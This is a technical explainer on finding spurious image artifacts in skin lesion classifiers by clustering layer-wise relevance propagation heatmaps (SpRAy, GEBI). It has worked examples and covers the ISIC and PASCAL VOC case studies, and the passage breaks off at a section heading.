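# Finding unlisted image artifacts in dermoscopy classifiers by clustering attribution maps

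## Skin lesion classifiers, image artifacts and attribution maps

A skin lesion classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that diagnoses a mole or other skin growth from a photograph. Researchers train it on thousands of photographs with known diagnoses. Many of these also show a ruler beside the mole, surgical ink, bubbles in the gel, or the dark rim of the instrument. These are called artifacts because they are not part of the lesion or the skin and have no causal bearing on the diagnosis. If an artifact appears more often with one diagnosis than with another, the network can learn to predict from the artifact instead of the lesion and still get good results.

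Researchers who suspect that a classifier relies on rulers in the images can test for that, but an artifact nobody has thought of is harder to find. Since 2019, researchers have tried to find such artifacts by computing an explanation for each of many predictions, clustering the explanations, and having a person look at the clusters that seem odd.

### Dermoscopy and the ISIC images

Dermoscopy is the examination of the skin through a dermatoscope, a hand-held magnifier with its own lamp. Bissoto and Avila explain in *Improving Skin Lesion Analysis with Generative Adversarial Networks* that the device evens out the effect of light on the lesion, so the image captures deeper detail than a standard camera can. Doctors judge that detail by rules of thumb. The best known is the ABCD rule (asymmetry, border, colour and diameter). With other rules, doctors count finer patterns such as pigment networks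 and globules.

The most important diagnosis is melanoma, a malignant tumour of the pigment cells (melanocytes). For one of its competitions, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) defined a nevus as a benign tumour of melanocytes and a seborrheic keratosis as a benign tumour of a different cell type, keratinocytes.

ISIC keeps the public archive that most of this research depends on. In 2019 the archive held more than 23,000 images, taken with a variety of devices at clinical centres in several countries (Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019, *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*). ISIC also runs a regular challenge, whose public data grew from 900 images in 2016 to more than 33,000 in 2020 (Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag, 2020, *The effects of masking in melanoma image classification with CNNs*). The 2019 challenge dataset, ISIC 2019, has 25,331 training images in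 eight categories: melanoma, nevus, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions. Some classifiers predict all eight categories, while others only separate malignant from benign and are usually measured by AUC (area under the ROC curve). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 50%.

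### How a ruler comes to predict melanoma

Artifacts are usually linked to diagnoses through the place where the image was taken. Bissoto (2024), in *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, represents this link as a causal graph in which a hospital's imaging practices introduce artifacts into its images, and the hospital's participation in the dataset links those practices to its patients' diagnoses.

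In a hypothetical dataset, a cancer centre contributes 500 images, 300 of them melanomas, and a general clinic contributes another 500, 50 of them melanomas. The centre places a ruler beside 80% of lesions and the clinic beside 10%, regardless of diagnosis. In the combined dataset, 54% of the images with a ruler show melanoma (245 of 450), compared with 19% of those without one (105 of 550). A network that used only the presence of a ruler would reach an AUC of about 69%.

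Researchers normally split the pool at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then contain images from the same two clinics in the same proportions, so the ruler also helps predict the diagnosis in the test set, and the test score doesn't show that the classifier relies on it. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, list this kind of split among the causes of the problem because it carries the same biases into both sets. The problem appears when people use the classifier at a third clinic with different habits.

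Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintended changes in his handler's posture and expression. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name to machine learning, where a Clever Hans strategy now means reaching correct predictions through a spurious correlation in the data. The standard example outside medicine, repeated in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is a network that tells wolves from huskies mainly by the snow in the picture.

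The best-known artifact in dermoscopy is the coloured patch, which Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, call a band-aid and describe as occurring mostly beside benign lesions. A classifier could therefore mistake a melanoma for a harmless lesion because there is a patch next to it. Pen marks may cause similar errors. In his 2024 talk, Bissoto cites results from the ISIC 2019 challenge in which classifiers caught 70% of melanomas on average but only 53% of those with pen marks. In the training images, pen marks were more common with actinic keratosis and basal cell carcinoma. The gap is consistent with a Clever Hans strategy but doesn't prove one, because the melanomas that doctors marked could also have been harder cases.

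### The experiment with the lesions blacked out

A 2019 result from Bissoto and colleagues made many people in the field take this seriously. They took 2,594 ISIC images of melanomas, nevi and seborrheic keratoses and removed the medical information in stages. First they blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible. Next they hid the outline too, by covering the lesion with a black rectangle. The rectangle's size still indicated the lesion's size, so in the last version they made every rectangle at least 250 pixels on a side, which hides about 70% of a 299 by 299 pixel image. For each version they trained a new network on 70% of the images and tested it on the other 30%, over ten random splits. They also trained on ISIC and tested on 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection.

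The original paper shows the results only as plots. A follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), gives the numbers and adds a test on the same images with everything outside the lesion replaced by the average training image.

| What the network saw | AUC on ISIC | AUC on ISIC, background averaged out | AUC on the Atlas after training on ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
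| Whole image | 86.3% | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| Lesion black, outline visible | 77.3% | 72.7% | 72.3% |
| Lesion under a rectangle | 77.1% | 67.0% | 71.3% |
| Rectangle over about 70% of the image | 71.1% | 59.8% | 71.5% |

With the lesion removed, the network still reached 71.1%. (Nunnari and colleagues cite a higher figure for the experiment, 0.74, against 0.88 for full images.) As a control, Bissoto and colleagues fed a network entirely black images, and it scored exactly 50%, the level expected by chance, so the 21 points above that need explaining. They also compared the 71.1% with the 67% that 157 German dermatologists had scored, but the comparison is loose because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images.

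The authors believed that the margins of the picture contain artifacts that correlate with the diagnosis. They thought it unlikely that the remaining skin held real medical information, since no standard diagnostic rule uses it. Part of the effect, however, comes from the rectangle itself. It was centred on the lesion, so its position shows where the lesion was, and lesions too big for the standard rectangle got a bigger one. With the background averaged out, the rectangle is almost the only thing that differs between images, and the AUC is 59.8%, so roughly half of the 21 points may come from the geometry of the box. The follow-up paper supports this. Bissoto and colleagues looked at which images their box-trained networks treated as similar, and found that lesion size and position mattered far more than they did for a network trained on whole images.

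The results also call for care because every network in the lower rows had trained on pictures with parts removed, so the experiment measures what a network can learn when it has nothing better to go on. A classifier that sees the whole lesion may rely on the margins much less. Averaging out the background lowered the whole-image network's score by 4.8 points. In the reverse experiment, on ISIC 2018 images, Nunnari and colleagues masked the outer 30% of each picture, and the AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.937. Both drops are real but small, and part of either could come from removing skin that carried useful information.

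The images therefore contain a shortcut, but we don't know what it is or how much an ordinary classifier relies on it. For the 2020 paper, Bissoto and colleagues annotated seven candidate artifacts by hand in all 2,594 images: dark corners, hair (a borderline case, since it is part of the patient), gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Networks could recognise each artifact with an AUC between 85% and 98%, but none of the artifacts was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. The correlations reported in their talk on the paper range from −0.13 for patches to 0.10 for rulers. By comparison, the ruler in the invented two-clinic example, which is enough to score 69%, would have a correlation of 0.37.

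The seven plausible causes on the list did not account for the result, and the authors offered two possible explanations. The network may add up many weak correlations, or it may rely on subtle differences in equipment or procedure that were not on the list and that a person would struggle to see. They thought the second more probable.

### Attribution maps and layer-wise relevance propagation

The other way to find artifacts is to examine the classifier instead of the dataset. An attribution map, or heatmap, gives each pixel a score for its contribution to one prediction, and if the high scores lie on a ruler, the classifier is relying on an artifact. Bissoto and colleagues tried this but gave up because one technique failed on their complicated network and another, Grad-CAM, produced maps too coarse to be useful. Most of the work on clustering uses a different method, layer-wise relevance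 propagation (LRP). It starts from the network's output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed.

A toy network with two input pixels, two hidden neurons and one output neuron illustrates the calculation. Pixel 1 lies on the lesion and has the value 1, and pixel 2 lies on a ruler and has the value 2.

- Hidden neuron A computes 3 × (pixel 1) + 0.5 × (pixel 2) = 3 + 1 = 4.
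- Hidden neuron B computes −1 × (pixel 1) + 2 × (pixel 2) = −1 + 4 = 3.
- The output, a score for melanoma, is A + 2 × B = 4 + 6 = 10.

(A and B would output zero if their sums were negative, as is usual in such networks.)

Going backwards, the output's 10 splits into 4 for A and 6 for B, since those were their contributions. Three quarters of A's value came from the lesion pixel and one quarter from the ruler, so A's relevance of 4 divides into 3 and 1. B is less tidy. Its value of 3 was the sum of −1 and 4, so its relevance of 6 divides into 6 × (−1/3) = −2 for the lesion pixel and 6 × (4/3) = 8 for the ruler. Adding up, the lesion pixel receives 3 − 2 = 1 and the ruler pixel 1 + 8 = 9. In symbols, with $x_i$ for the value of input $i$ and $w_{ij}$ for the weight from $i$ to neuron $j$, the relevance of $i$ is

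$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

The relevance totals match at every level: 1 + 9 = 4 + 6 = 10. This is the conservation rule of LRP, and it means that the pixel values in the finished heatmap add up to the actual output score. In real networks the rule holds only approximately, because constant terms in the neurons absorb some relevance and practical versions of the formula add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number near zero.

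The intermediate values, 4 for A and 6 for B, are also useful. They are latent relevances, meaning the relevance that each unit inside the network receives for this prediction.

The heatmap assigns 9 points of the melanoma score to the ruler, but setting the ruler pixel to zero lowers the score by 7. A drops to 3, B's sum becomes negative so B outputs zero, and the score falls from 10 to 3. The two amounts differ, even in a network this small, because a heatmap divides up the score the network gave and does not predict what the network would do with a different image. A suspicious heatmap therefore still needs a test on altered images.

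Some artifacts have no fixed place in the picture, such as a slight colour shift from one make of camera. For those, a direction in the network's activations, called a concept activation vector (CAV), can be more useful than a map of pixels. A researcher collects images with and without the artifact, records one layer's activations for each image, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's weights are the CAV, and the sum of a new image's activations multiplied by those weights measures how strongly the artifact is present. If the CAV for "ruler" in the toy network were (0.6, 0.8), the image with the ruler, whose hidden activations are (4, 3), would score 4.8, and the image without it, at (3, 0), would score 1.8. Pahde and colleagues warn that weights trained only to separate the groups can pick up other differences between them, and they prefer a variant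 that estimates the artifact's own signal. Every supervised version needs example images of the artifact, so someone must already have found it.

### Detecting a listed bias and discovering an unlisted one

Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, distinguish bias detection, which looks for a bias someone defined in advance, from bias discovery, which looks for biases nobody has defined. Annotating seven artifacts and correlating each with the diagnosis is detection, and so is training a concept activation vector (CAV) for rulers. Detection gives clear results for the listed artifacts but doesn't reveal unlisted ones.

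The categories on a list of artifacts can also differ from the features a network learns. Bissoto and colleagues examined the network they had trained on whole images and found that it grouped images by oval silhouettes, a category unlikely to appear on such a list. Dark corners, gel bubbles, ink marks and the border of a large lesion can all form these silhouettes, and the network did not seem to have separate features for dark corners and ink.

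Heatmaps don't require a list of artifacts, but someone has to look at them, and ISIC 2019 has 25,331 images. Sauter and colleagues write that it is laborious and tiring for pathologists to go through heatmaps one at a time and work out what the highlighted regions have in common. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), from the 2019 paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues, uses a clustering algorithm to sort the heatmaps.

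To find unlisted artifacts, researchers compute a trained classifier's attribution map for every image of one diagnosis and cluster the maps by similarity. Someone who knows dermoscopy then names what the images in each cluster share, if anything. The researchers add the suspected artifact to other images, or remove it, and measure whether the predictions change. If they do, the researchers train a concept activation vector (CAV) on the images already found, rank the rest of the dataset by it to find more examples, and correct the data or the model.

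## Clustering attribution maps step by step

SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues call semi-automated because a person still has to interpret the clusters, has six steps:

1. Choose one class, such as melanoma, and compute an LRP heatmap for every image in it.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and put their values on a common scale.
3. Link each heatmap to the few that are most similar to it, which produces a graph.
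4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the graph, the Laplacian, and look for a jump that indicates the number of clusters.
5. Assign every heatmap to a cluster.
6. Plot the heatmaps as points in two dimensions and look at the images in the clusters that stand apart.

There is more than one way to carry out most of these steps, and the choice can decide whether an artifact shows up.

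### Preparing the heatmaps

An LRP heatmap explains the score for one class. If researchers clustered melanoma and nevus heatmaps together, the clusters would probably follow the diagnoses, and a small group of melanoma images containing a ruler could go unnoticed. Researchers therefore usually run SpRAy on one class at a time. They also have to choose which score to explain when the classifier is wrong. If it mistakes a melanoma for a nevus because of a coloured patch, the patch should appear as positive evidence in the heatmap for the nevus score, but it may have negative values or none in the heatmap for the melanoma score.

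The basic LRP rule gives noisy heatmaps in deep networks, as Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI). Researchers therefore use variants of the rule and match them to the layers of the network. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, combined three variants. For the middle layers they used the γ rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions:

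$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k x_k (w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)} R_j$$

Here $w_{ij}^+$ equals the weight if the weight is positive and zero otherwise, and the researcher sets γ. Setting γ = 0 gives the basic rule. In the previous section's toy network, the basic rule gave the ruler pixel 9 of the 10 points and the lesion pixel 1. With γ = 1, the ruler pixel gets about 7.9 and the lesion pixel about 2.1, although the network and its prediction are the same. Changing the rule can also change the clusters, so every heatmap in an analysis needs the same settings.

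The next step is to downsize the heatmaps. The neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, so a full heatmap has more than 51,000 values. They divided each heatmap into a 20 by 20 grid and added up the relevance in each cell, to make the later steps faster and the statistics easier. This also makes the comparison less sensitive to small shifts in position. Two heatmaps that highlight the same thin ruler a few pixels apart barely overlap at full size, but they look nearly the same on a coarse grid. The main findings stayed the same with grids of 5, 10 and 50 cells a side, but those findings come from ordinary photographs. Scattered gel bubbles or single hairs might be lost on a 5 by 5 grid.

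The values also need a common scale. Under LRP's conservation rule, the values in a heatmap add up to roughly the output score, so more confident predictions have larger values. Without normalisation, clustering could partly group the images by confidence. One remedy is to divide each heatmap by the sum of its absolute values.

LRP gives a value for each of a pixel's three colour channels, and people usually add the three together to draw the heatmap, which loses the colour information. In one test, Anders, Weber and colleagues coloured a fifth of the handwritten digits in one class and trained a network on the result. They kept the channels separate when they clustered the heatmaps, because the colour was the artifact. The same precaution makes sense for surgical ink and coloured patches.

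### Linking similar heatmaps

After preparation, each heatmap is a list of perhaps 400 numbers, and a computer can measure the distance between any two lists. The usual measure is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Another option is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two heatmaps.

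SpRAy links each heatmap to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The affinity $w_{ij}$ between heatmaps $i$ and $j$ is 1 if they are linked and 0 otherwise. Being a neighbour isn't always mutual, because an unusual heatmap's nearest neighbours may have many other heatmaps closer to them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore count a link if it exists in either direction. They also tried using the actual distances between neighbours instead of ones, and the eigenvalues changed only slightly.

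A graph allows clusters of any shape. K-means, a common alternative, assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, so it works best when clusters are compact. Heatmaps of a dark rim that grows gradually from a sliver to a full ring would form a long chain, with very different heatmaps at the two ends. A graph keeps this chain in one cluster because each heatmap is linked to the next.

The number of neighbours, $k$, matters more. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed a standard recommendation to set $k = \log(n)$ for $n$ images, which is about 7 for a class of 1,000. A larger $k$ starts to merge separate clusters, and a smaller one can split a single cluster. The choice also limits how rare an artifact can be and still form its own cluster. Every heatmap must have at least $k$ links, so if only five images contain a certain kind of ruler and $k$ is 7, all five have links to images without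 it.

### Reading the number of clusters from the eigenvalues

Suppose a class has only six heatmaps. In four of them the relevance is centred on the lesion, and in the other two it is centred on a corner of the picture. To keep the arithmetic short, let the affinity be 1 between heatmaps of the same kind, 0.05 between heatmaps of different kinds, and 0 between a heatmap and itself. (A real neighbour graph would have ones and zeros only, with an occasional link between the groups where this example has small affinities.)

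The degree of a heatmap is the sum of its affinities. For a lesion heatmap it is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 3.1, and for a corner heatmap it is 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2. If $W$ is the table of affinities and $D$ is a table with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the Laplacian and its normalised form are

$$L = D - W, \qquad L_{\text{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In $L_{\text{sym}}$, every diagonal entry is 1. Every other entry is minus the affinity, divided by the square root of the product of the two degrees. That gives −0.32 between two lesion heatmaps, −0.83 between the two corner heatmaps and −0.03 between one of each.

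An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only scales when it multiplies them, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The number of zero eigenvalues of a Laplacian equals the number of completely separate groups in the graph. Each row of $L$ contains a heatmap's degree and, with a minus sign, its affinities. If a group has no links to the outside, the entries in that group's columns add up to zero in every row. A list with a 1 for each member of the group and a 0 for everything else is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero.

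In the example, weak links join the two groups, so only one eigenvalue is exactly zero. The six are about 0, 0.20, 1.32, 1.32, 1.32 and 1.83. The first two are small, and then comes a jump of more than 1. This jump is the eigengap, and its place after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters. The gap depends on how strongly the groups are connected:

| Affinity between the groups | Eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian | Largest gap |
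|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1.33, 1.33, 1.33, 2.00 | after the second |
| 0.05 | 0, 0.20, 1.32, 1.32, 1.32, 1.83 | after the second |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.92, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.33 | after the first |

In the last row, the corner heatmaps still differ from the others, but the eigenvalues now indicate a single cluster. Lapuschkin and colleagues show the same effect with data simulated from four bell curves. The gap after the fourth eigenvalue is clear when the curves are narrow or overlap a little, but disappears when they overlap a lot.

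The 0.20 in the example is the sum of two shares. A lesion heatmap has 3% of its affinity with the other group (0.1 out of 3.1), and a corner heatmap has 17% (0.2 out of 1.2). Most of the total comes from the smaller group, so a few stray links can hide a rare artifact even when they would make no difference to a common one.

Normalising the Laplacian also affects the number of clusters read from the eigenvalues. Without it, the example's eigenvalues would be 0, 0.3, 2.2, 4.1, 4.1 and 4.1. The gaps after the second and third would both be 1.9, so the number of clusters could be two or three. Unnormalised eigenvalues also grow with the degrees, while normalised ones always lie between 0 and 2. Lapuschkin and colleagues chose the normalised version so that they could compare classes with different numbers of images.

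### Assigning clusters and plotting them

The eigenvectors show which heatmaps belong together. In the example, the first two eigenvectors have the values (0.46, 0.20) for each of the four lesion heatmaps and (0.28, −0.65) for both corner heatmaps. These two numbers can replace the list of 400 for each heatmap. The spectral embedding, written $\Phi$, is the table with one such row for each heatmap and one column for each eigenvector the researcher keeps.

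Any ordinary clustering method can now divide the rows. K-means is a common choice, and the eigengap gives the number of clusters it needs. Agglomerative clustering starts with each heatmap in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest clusters. DBSCAN and HDBSCAN find dense regions and can leave stray points unassigned, which helps if a class has many odd images with nothing in common.

Real classes have hundreds or thousands of heatmaps and more than two useful eigenvectors, so researchers also use t-SNE or UMAP to plot the heatmaps in two dimensions. These algorithms are designed to keep close neighbours close together. The clustering doesn't need this step, and the plot can mislead because the distance between two far-apart clusters is a poor measure of how different they are.

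In the original version of SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the plot from the neighbour graph, turning each affinity into a distance. The clusters came from the eigenvectors, so the cluster colours might not match the positions of the points. In 2020, Anders and colleagues instead made the plot from the rows of $\Phi$, which also determine the clusters. Colours and positions now mostly match, which makes it easier to pick out a group and look at its images.

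The best clusters to inspect are small, dense and far from the main one. A small cluster means that the classifier treats a minority of the images differently from the rest, and a dense one means that their heatmaps are very similar. In the ImageNet photo collection, Anders and colleagues found such a cluster in the garbage truck class, and all its images had the same watermark. The carton class contained two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the centre and one in Latin letters at the bottom right. In the stole (shawl) class, they found a less clearly separated cluster of shop mannequins with high relevance on the heads.

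### The watermark on the horse photographs

The best-known SpRAy result comes from Lapuschkin and colleagues' comparison of two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that measures edge patterns in small patches, summarises them for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The second was a neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL images.

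The network's mean average precision was 72%, much better than the older Fisher vector classifier's 60%. (Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain an object above those that don't.) For horses, though, the two scored almost the same, at 81.6% and 80.5%, so the scores gave no sign of a problem with how the Fisher vector classifier handled horses.

In the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's lay on a photographer's watermark in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a watermark, and those pictures came from a single online archive of horse photographs. The data had been public for years, but apparently nobody had noticed the watermarks.

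Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the watermark from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as a horse. Across the whole test set, the Fisher vector classifier also found considerably more of the horses in pictures with the watermark than in pictures without it, while the watermark made little difference to the network's results.

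According to the paper, someone found the watermark by looking through heatmaps before SpRAy was used, so the horse class tests whether SpRAy can recover a known artifact. *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, a web page from Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, instead credits SpRAy with finding the watermark.

It did. For the Fisher vector heatmaps, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe four groups:

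- pictures in which the relevance lay on a horse and rider
- upright pictures with relevance on the watermark
- wide pictures with relevance on the watermark
- pictures with relevance on wooden hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings

For both the network's heatmaps and the photographs themselves, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates one cluster. The watermark covers only a few pixels, so it has little effect on how similar two photographs look.

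The watermark produced two clusters, presumably because it lands in a different part of the grid in portrait images than in landscape ones. Rulers in dermoscopy images can lie along any side, so they could split into four clusters, each small enough to overlook. Whoever inspects the clusters should check whether several of them show the same thing.

Both classifiers' accuracy seemed to differ between pictures with and without hurdles. But the network's heatmaps showed relevance on the jumping horse and its rider, and hardly any on the hurdle. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and that pose could explain the difference. Comparing accuracy with and without an object therefore doesn't establish that a classifier uses the object.

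Using SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a new problem in the aeroplane class of the neural network, which had looked like the sounder of the two models. The network needs square images, so they had shrunk each photograph until its longer side was 256 pixels and filled the remaining space by repeating the border pixels. For most aeroplanes, this produced plain blue strips. They had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing anything wrong. SpRAy then showed large eigengaps for aeroplanes, and in one cluster the relevance lay on the strips. When they filled the space differently, the network's output changed strongly.

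The strips are the better evidence for the method, because the researchers had looked and missed them. Nobody could have found them in the dataset, since the software creates them when it prepares the images for the network. Dermoscopy images go through similar preparation.

### Ranking classes with the separability score

A person can look at the eigenvalues of 20 classes and pick out the ones with large gaps. The version of ImageNet that Anders and colleagues studied in 2020 has 1,000 classes, so they added a score, τ, that ranks the classes by how cleanly their clusters separate.

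The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, a classical method for finding the directions in which groups of points differ most. Let $x_i$ be the row of the spectral embedding for heatmap $i$, let $\mu_k$ be the mean of the rows in cluster $k$, and let $\mu$ be the mean of all rows. For a clustering into $K$ clusters $c_1, \dots, c_K$, the scatter within the clusters and the scatter between them are

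$$S^{(w)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{x_i \in c_k} (x_i - \mu_k)(x_i - \mu_k)^\top, \qquad S^{(b)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top$$

Fisher's method looks for directions $v$ in which the second is large compared with the first, usually by maximising the ratio

$$\frac{v^\top S^{(b)} v}{v^\top S^{(w)} v}$$

The separability $R(C)$ of a clustering $C$ is the value that this objective reaches. Anders and colleagues compute it for a whole set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings and take the average:

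$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

An example with one number per heatmap shows how the ratio behaves. Suppose one cluster contains four heatmaps with the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the other contains two with the values −0.6 and −0.7. The scatter between the clusters is 0.40, the scatter within them is 0.025, and the ratio is about 16. Now suppose the six values are −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the algorithm again splits them into the first four and the last two. The ratio is now 0.9. A clustering algorithm set to find two clusters will split evenly spread data, and the low ratio shows that the split means little.

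Averaging over many clusterings means the researcher doesn't have to choose a single number of clusters. In one analysis, Anders and colleagues used every number from 2 to 32. The formula for $S^{(b)}$ also gives each cluster equal weight, so a distant cluster of 20 images counts as much as a main cluster of 2,000.

To compare clusters within a class, Anders and colleagues left out one at a time and recalculated τ. The cluster whose removal lowers τ most contributes most to the separation, so it is a sensible one to inspect first.

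On ImageNet, the laptop class stood out with a very high τ. It contains a large cluster of almost identical pictures that show the same laptop from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on the lid. A high τ is only a reason to inspect a class, and an artifact can still be present when τ is low. Ranking classes saves less work for skin lesions, because reading the eigenvalues for the eight categories of ISIC 2019 takes only a few minutes. Ordering the clusters within melanoma or nevus is probably more useful.

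### The software

Three free packages cover the whole SpRAy procedure. Zennit computes the heatmaps, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser. Anders and colleagues describe the packages in their 2026 paper, but researchers had already used them for the ImageNet analysis that introduced τ.

Zennit works with PyTorch, a common library for neural networks. Its main advantage over other PyTorch tools is that it can assign different LRP rules to different layers. LRP may give different heatmaps for two networks that compute the same function with different arrangements of layers. Many networks, for example, contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values between other layers. To address this, Zennit can temporarily merge these layers with their neighbours before it calculates relevance, which improves the heatmaps.

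In CoRelAy, the analyst specifies the sequence of steps and can replace any of them. The example in the paper keeps eight eigenvectors, runs k-means with every number of clusters from 2 to 20, and makes a t-SNE plot. The program stores intermediate results, so an analyst can try a different clustering method without recalculating the neighbour graph. Comparing settings is useful because there is no single correct one, and a cluster that appears under only one setting deserves less confidence.

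ViRelAy shows the results on one screen. The analyst chooses a class, a clustering and a type of plot, and the heatmaps appear as coloured points beside a chart of the eigenvalues. Selecting points displays the corresponding images. The analyst can switch between the original image, the heatmap alone, and the heatmap on top of a grey version of the image. The overlay is best for coarse heatmaps, because it can be hard to tell from the heatmap alone which object lies under a bright area. Very fine heatmaps are easier to read without the overlay.

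To demonstrate the software, Anders and colleagues repeated the horse analysis. They first compared the plots of different classes. The birds formed one even cloud, while the horses had several small clusters away from the main one. They selected some points from a drop-shaped cluster at the bottom of the plot, and every selected image had a copyright notice along its lower edge. The overlay showed that the relevance lay on the notice. The other outlying clusters contained the same artifact, with a slightly different notice in each. They point out that the watermark was already known, so the exercise shows that the tools make it easy to find, but an unfamiliar artifact could take longer to recognise.

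An analyst with a skin lesion classifier would work in much the same way, with one category for each diagnosis. If the images in an outlying cluster all show a ruler, and the relevance lies on it, the analyst can save the selection to a file or send colleagues a link to it. A dermatologist could then check whether the shared feature has any diagnostic meaning.

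## Clustering heatmaps alone, heatmaps with images, or concept relevances

SpRAy's clustering steps work on any list of numbers, so the analyst has to decide what goes into it. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the shrunken heatmap. Later researchers added the image to the heatmap or replaced the heatmap with relevances from inside the network. This choice determines which images count as similar and therefore which artifacts can form a cluster.

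### Heatmaps and the position of an artifact

Two heatmaps are close together when their relevance falls in the same places, so clustering them suits artifacts that always appear in the same position, such as the dark rim of the instrument and some rulers. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on skin diagnosis, describes a bright ruler that recurs in the upper right corner of images in HAM10000, a public dermoscopy collection. The researchers removed it from their heatmaps by setting every value in that corner to zero, which works only because the ruler's position hardly varies.

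Rulers along different sides of the picture may end up in separate clusters, as the watermarks on the horse photographs did. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2021), in *Towards Explainable Classifiers Using the Counterfactual Approach*, point out the opposite problem, that different features can end up in the same cluster. If one picture has a ruler along the bottom edge and another has a lesion with an unusual structure near the bottom, both heatmaps have high relevance in the same place, so the two pictures can be grouped together. The ruler is an artifact, but the structure may be a good reason for the diagnosis. A person who opens this cluster sees a mixture and may dismiss it.

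### Joining the heatmap and the image

Mikołajczyk and colleagues wanted the clustering to take account of what lies under the relevance as well as where it falls. Their method, GEBI (Global Explanations for Bias Identification), changes SpRAy as follows:

1. Choose images from one class and compute a heatmap for each.
2. Even out the contrast of the images, and normalise images and heatmaps in the same way.
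3. Reduce each image to 10 numbers and each heatmap to 20, using an algorithm called Isomap.
4. Join the two lists, so that 30 numbers describe each image.
5. Cluster these lists and look at the images in each cluster.
6. If a cluster suggests an artifact, insert the artifact into other images and measure how the predictions change.

Isomap replaces the shrinking step. It links each item to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between any two items along the links. If $\delta_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest path between items $i$ and $j$, Isomap looks for short lists of numbers $y_i$ and $y_j$ whose ordinary distance is about the same:

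$$\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert \approx \delta_{ij}$$

Mikołajczyk and colleagues made the change because shrinking the images heavily loses the fine structures that interest doctors. It keeps the general colours, but these are similar in most skin lesion images, which show a dark lesion in the middle and lighter skin around it. Isomap works from the larger images, but a small structure still changes only a few pixels and so may have little effect on the distances Isomap starts from.

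The effect of joining the lists is easy to calculate. If $a_i$ is the reduced image and $b_i$ the reduced heatmap, the squared distance between two joined lists is the sum of the two separate squared distances:

$$d_{ij}^2 = \lVert a_i - a_j \rVert^2 + \lVert b_i - b_j \rVert^2$$

If two pictures with a ruler along the bottom are 1 apart in both heatmap and image, their joined distance is √2, or about 1.4. A picture with an unusual lesion structure near the bottom might also be 1 away from the first picture in heatmap but 3 away in image. Its joined distance is √10, or about 3.2, so adding the image distance separates it from the ruler pictures. A picture with a ruler on the left might be 4 away from the first in heatmap and 2 away in image, which gives about 4.5. GEBI therefore helps to separate different features that appear in the same place, but it doesn't group pictures of the same feature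 when its position varies.

The analyst also has to choose how much weight to give the image. Mikołajczyk and colleagues got the best results with about half as many Isomap dimensions for the image as for the heatmap. With 10 dimensions for the image and 20 for the heatmap, the heatmap would supply two thirds of the squared distance on average if all 30 varied equally. Isomap dimensions don't vary equally, so the actual balance depends on how widely the images and the heatmaps are spread.

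### What GEBI found in skin lesion images

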